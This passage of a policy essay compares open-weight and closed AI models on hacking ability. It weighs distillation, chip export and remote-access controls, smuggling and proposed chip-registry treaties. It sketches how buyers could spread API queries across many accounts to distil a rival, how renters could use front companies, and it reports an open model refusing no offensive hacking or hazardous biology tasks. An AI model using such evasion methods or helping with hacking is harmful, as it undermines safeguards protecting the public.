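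Officials in June, however, were worried about hacking rather than general ability, and the gap in hacking is wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a summary of the research group's findings, puts that gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. The best open model on Epoch's hacking index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step simulated break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. Nobody defended the simulated network, so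 neither result shows how the models would do against a real security team.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap in hacking grew between July and October. They also do not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November.

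All these figures may be a little low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use. Anthropic had Mythos Preview by April but kept it from the public, so the gap between the best model and the best free one is longer than his 93 days.

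CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed US models, although it was probably the best open model when it came out. But GLM-5.2 also came with fewer restraints. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks in its tests.

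### Learning from a rival's answers

One reason the gap stays short is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a better one. The developer sends many questions to the rival's API, saves the answers, and trains its own model to predict them word by word, without access to the rival's weights. In the original, stricter sense of distillation, the student model also learns the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token, which an API usually does not reveal.

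Distillation works well when the student model is not too small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for students trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. The table shows how many weights each model uses per token and its scores on competition mathematics (AIME) and advanced science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | GPQA |
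|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distilling a model doesn't take much text. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they would cost $100,000, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, which would cost $2.5 million at the same price.

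The measures that protect weights do not help here. A cap on outgoing traffic would not stop a buyer from collecting 4 billion tokens of answers, because the company sells answers and a data centre generating a million tokens a second produces that many in 67 minutes. A buyer could also spread the questions over 1,000 accounts for 60 days, so that each account received about 67,000 tokens a day, which a busy programmer might easily use. Lithium suppliers do not have this problem, because a customer can't learn to enrich lithium by buying a lot of it.

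Distillation has limits, though. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it lets a developer reach a given level of broad ability with several times less computation. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. If distillation cut the computation needed to a third, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing would still be at more than a threefold disadvantage. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, and a developer still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning.

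A student model also cannot copy a teacher model it cannot query. A developer that offers its best model only to selected customers prevents most copying of this kind, and a licence that restricted hosted access could do the same. Either restriction would also deny the model to honest customers.

Rivals can also copy ideas. Epoch AI points out that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI showed that models could be trained to reason at length, several competitors did the same within months. Just knowing that it could be done helped them, and a licence on weights would not have kept that knowledge from them.

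### Licensing the plant instead of the product

If a licence on the finished model comes too late, governments could license production instead. Nuclear export rules already do something like this by covering the plants that separate lithium-6 as well as the lithium-6 itself. For AI, the closest equivalent to a separation plant is a data centre full of advanced chips.

Comparing AI chips to nuclear materials works better than most comparisons between AI and nuclear materials, because chips can't be copied like files. Chips are also harder to make than much nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three companies.

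The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a paper by the Brazilian government adviser Vinicius Gomes, cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, so two governments could in principle oversee about nine-tenths of the total.

Belfield suggests introducing controls in stages. Developers would first tell the government about large training runs in advance, later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval. To catch secret runs, auditors could send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that didn't return a solution in time might be running undeclared work.

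Suppose an operator has diverted 5% of its chips to a secret run and an auditor challenges 100 of them. The chance of picking at least one diverted chip is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

If the operator had diverted only 1%, the chance would be about 63%. This resembles how nuclear inspectors choose containers to open, and it has the same weakness, since nobody can challenge a chip in a building they don't know about. A chip that doesn't respond is also weaker evidence of diversion than an empty container, because it may only be serving customers.

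A production licence for AI has two weaknesses that one for lithium-6 would not have. First, lithium separation plants have few legitimate users, whereas banks, universities and film studios all use AI chips, so a licensing office would have far more legitimate users to deal with. Second, a secret lithium plant's output is limited by its size, but a secret training run has to succeed only once. If the developer then publishes the weights, even countries that obeyed the rules can download the model the rules were meant to prevent.

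Chip controls do more to stop people from training models than from using them. Running a published model takes far fewer chips than training it did, and the number needed for a given level of performance falls over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Renting and smuggling chips

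The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in other countries. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could buy them legally and let a Beijing company train a model on them over the internet.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against this on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is now required for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of them.

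It also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear diversion, but generally exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen the Bureau issue a rule it had not written.

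The rule looks legally sounder than the June order against Anthropic because it licenses a physical item and regulates remote use through a license condition, so officials do not have to argue that renting out a computer is an export. But it will be harder to enforce than a rule on shipments. The operator has to find out who really owns each customer, and a customer that wants to hide can use an unrelated company as a front or divide its work among several providers.

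Ansari argues more broadly that chip controls depend on abilities they don't provide: verifying how a buyer uses chips after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping restricted users from renting equivalent computing power. The November rule makes such rentals unlawful without a licence, but officials still need a way to detect them.

Some companies smuggle chips. Gomes describes a network that used falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. That is a large supply for a start-up, but it is less than 1% of the cost of one of a leading developer's newest data centres, which cost tens of billions of dollars each. Other networks surely exist, but it would take a great many to supply a frontier training run. Someone who only wants to run a published model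 could manage with one small shipment.

### Does denial speed up rivals?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that these controls defeat their own purpose. They say that after three years of chip restrictions, the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, and Chinese companies had learned to build cheaper models and had given them away. On the OpenRouter marketplace, Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

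Their clearest example is how others responded to the June shutdown. The day after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have also built national models on Qwen.

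The shutdown cannot have caused anyone to train GLM-5.2, because training such a model takes too long. It may have affected the timing, and it certainly gave Z.ai a selling point. The long-term effect on customers could be more serious. A hospital or ministry that lost Fable 5 without warning has a good reason to want a model nobody can switch off, and an open-weight model is the obvious choice.

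Their evidence that chip controls backfired is weaker. OpenRouter is a poor guide to the market because, as Epoch AI notes, most Claude users probably do not go through it. Price also explains much of the demand. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), a technology executive says that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than the best ones and are good enough for many routine tasks.

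It is also unclear whether the gap has been closing. Epoch AI describes a roughly constant lag and quotes Zhipu AI's chief executive saying the gap may be widening. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025. Nobody knows what Chinese companies would have achieved with unlimited access to the best chips, but they would have had more computing power, which Epoch AI considers the most important factor in who can compete at the frontier.

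Graylin and Rosenwasser report that when the United States allowed some sales of a better chip, the H200, China discouraged its companies from buying it to support Chinese chip makers. They take this as a sign that China does not put winning the AI race above every other goal. It also suggests that China wants its own chips whether or not the United States sells it any. If so, the controls may have strengthened a policy China would have followed anyway, and lifting them would not reverse it.

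Gomes also objects on safety grounds, arguing that when a government restricts access without offering an alternative, users move from auditable services to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware. This is plausible for ordinary users, who would otherwise have stayed with a monitored service, but it applies less to attackers, who already had reason to avoid monitoring.

### What are a few months worth?

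The case for protecting a short lead is that defenders can use it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. A company with early access to a closed model can find and repair flaws in its software before attackers can download a model that is as good. Mythos 5's approved partners were doing this in June.

For a model like Fable 5, that time was at most about five months. Anthropic released it on 9 June, and by 4 November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index. A software company can fix many flaws in five months, but that is short for hospitals or power companies that update their systems once or twice a year. A restriction on lithium-6 that delayed a weapons programme by only five months would look like a failure.

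The newsletter writer Tom Uren doubts that even this much is available. He argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot (Uren 2026). He was commenting on a warning in which the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Tests since then suggest his conclusion was premature. AISI cautioned in July that its results did not show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

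Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, and Axios cited it as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But those benchmarks were mostly general, and K3 was still weak at hacking. Only its successor in October did well on Moonshot's own test. Amodei's estimate therefore held up slightly better than the July headlines implied.

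A lead also protects against some attacks better than others. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker with a free model half a year behind the frontier can therefore exploit a flaw once the fix is public. Keeping the best models from attackers helps most with flaws that nobody has found yet, and only if defenders find them first and deliver the fixes quickly.

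Officials who use a licence to gain time should therefore specify how that time will be used. They could give early access to the people who maintain widely used software, including those abroad, and let the restriction expire when comparable open weights appear. The June order instead cut off defenders along with everyone else and had no end date.

A delay of a few months would be worth much less against some dangers. Software companies can repair a flaw in days, but nobody can immunize a population against a new pathogen that quickly. If an open model could help an amateur make one, a licence that delayed its release by half a year would mostly postpone the problem. Governments would need either a much longer delay or an agreement covering everyone able to publish such a model.

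### An agency for chips

Belfield proposes that kind of agreement. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set standards for national regulators and check that they were enforcing them. A Secure Chips Agreement would be the counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every advanced chip would have an identity number and an entry in a registry, and auditors would check at random that chips were at their registered locations. Countries without an approved regulator could not import advanced chips.

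The offer resembles the nuclear one, in which states accept inspection in return for help with civilian technology. It is more likely to attract countries that need foreign chips than countries that can make their own. China, the most important example, publishes many of the best open models and is trying to become self-sufficient in chips, so a threat to cut off imports loses force each year.

Gomes also wants an international body, but one that governs the hardware and leaves the weights open. Chips would prove what software they were running and limit the computing power of anyone who refused this check. Countries without large data centres could then keep using free models. Only 39 countries have public cloud facilities, and 30 of those have the chips that AI needs, so many governments can control a model only if they download it.

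Both plans depend on technology that is not ready. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into the chip, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Older chips without meters would stay in use during that time. More companies may also learn to make advanced chips by then, and the idea is practical because so few companies make them now.

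More efficient training would also undermine the plans. If a developer could build a dangerous model with a modest number of chips, inspectors would have to watch thousands of ordinary data centres instead of a few dozen enormous ones. Belfield accepts that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if frontier models stopped needing ever larger training runs.

An agreement could start without the meters. The US and Chinese governments already have power over most of the companies that publish the strongest open models, and each could require its companies to test whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons before uploading its weights. Each government could check the other's compliance on releases by looking at what appeared online, but it could not see the models that the other's laboratories had not released.
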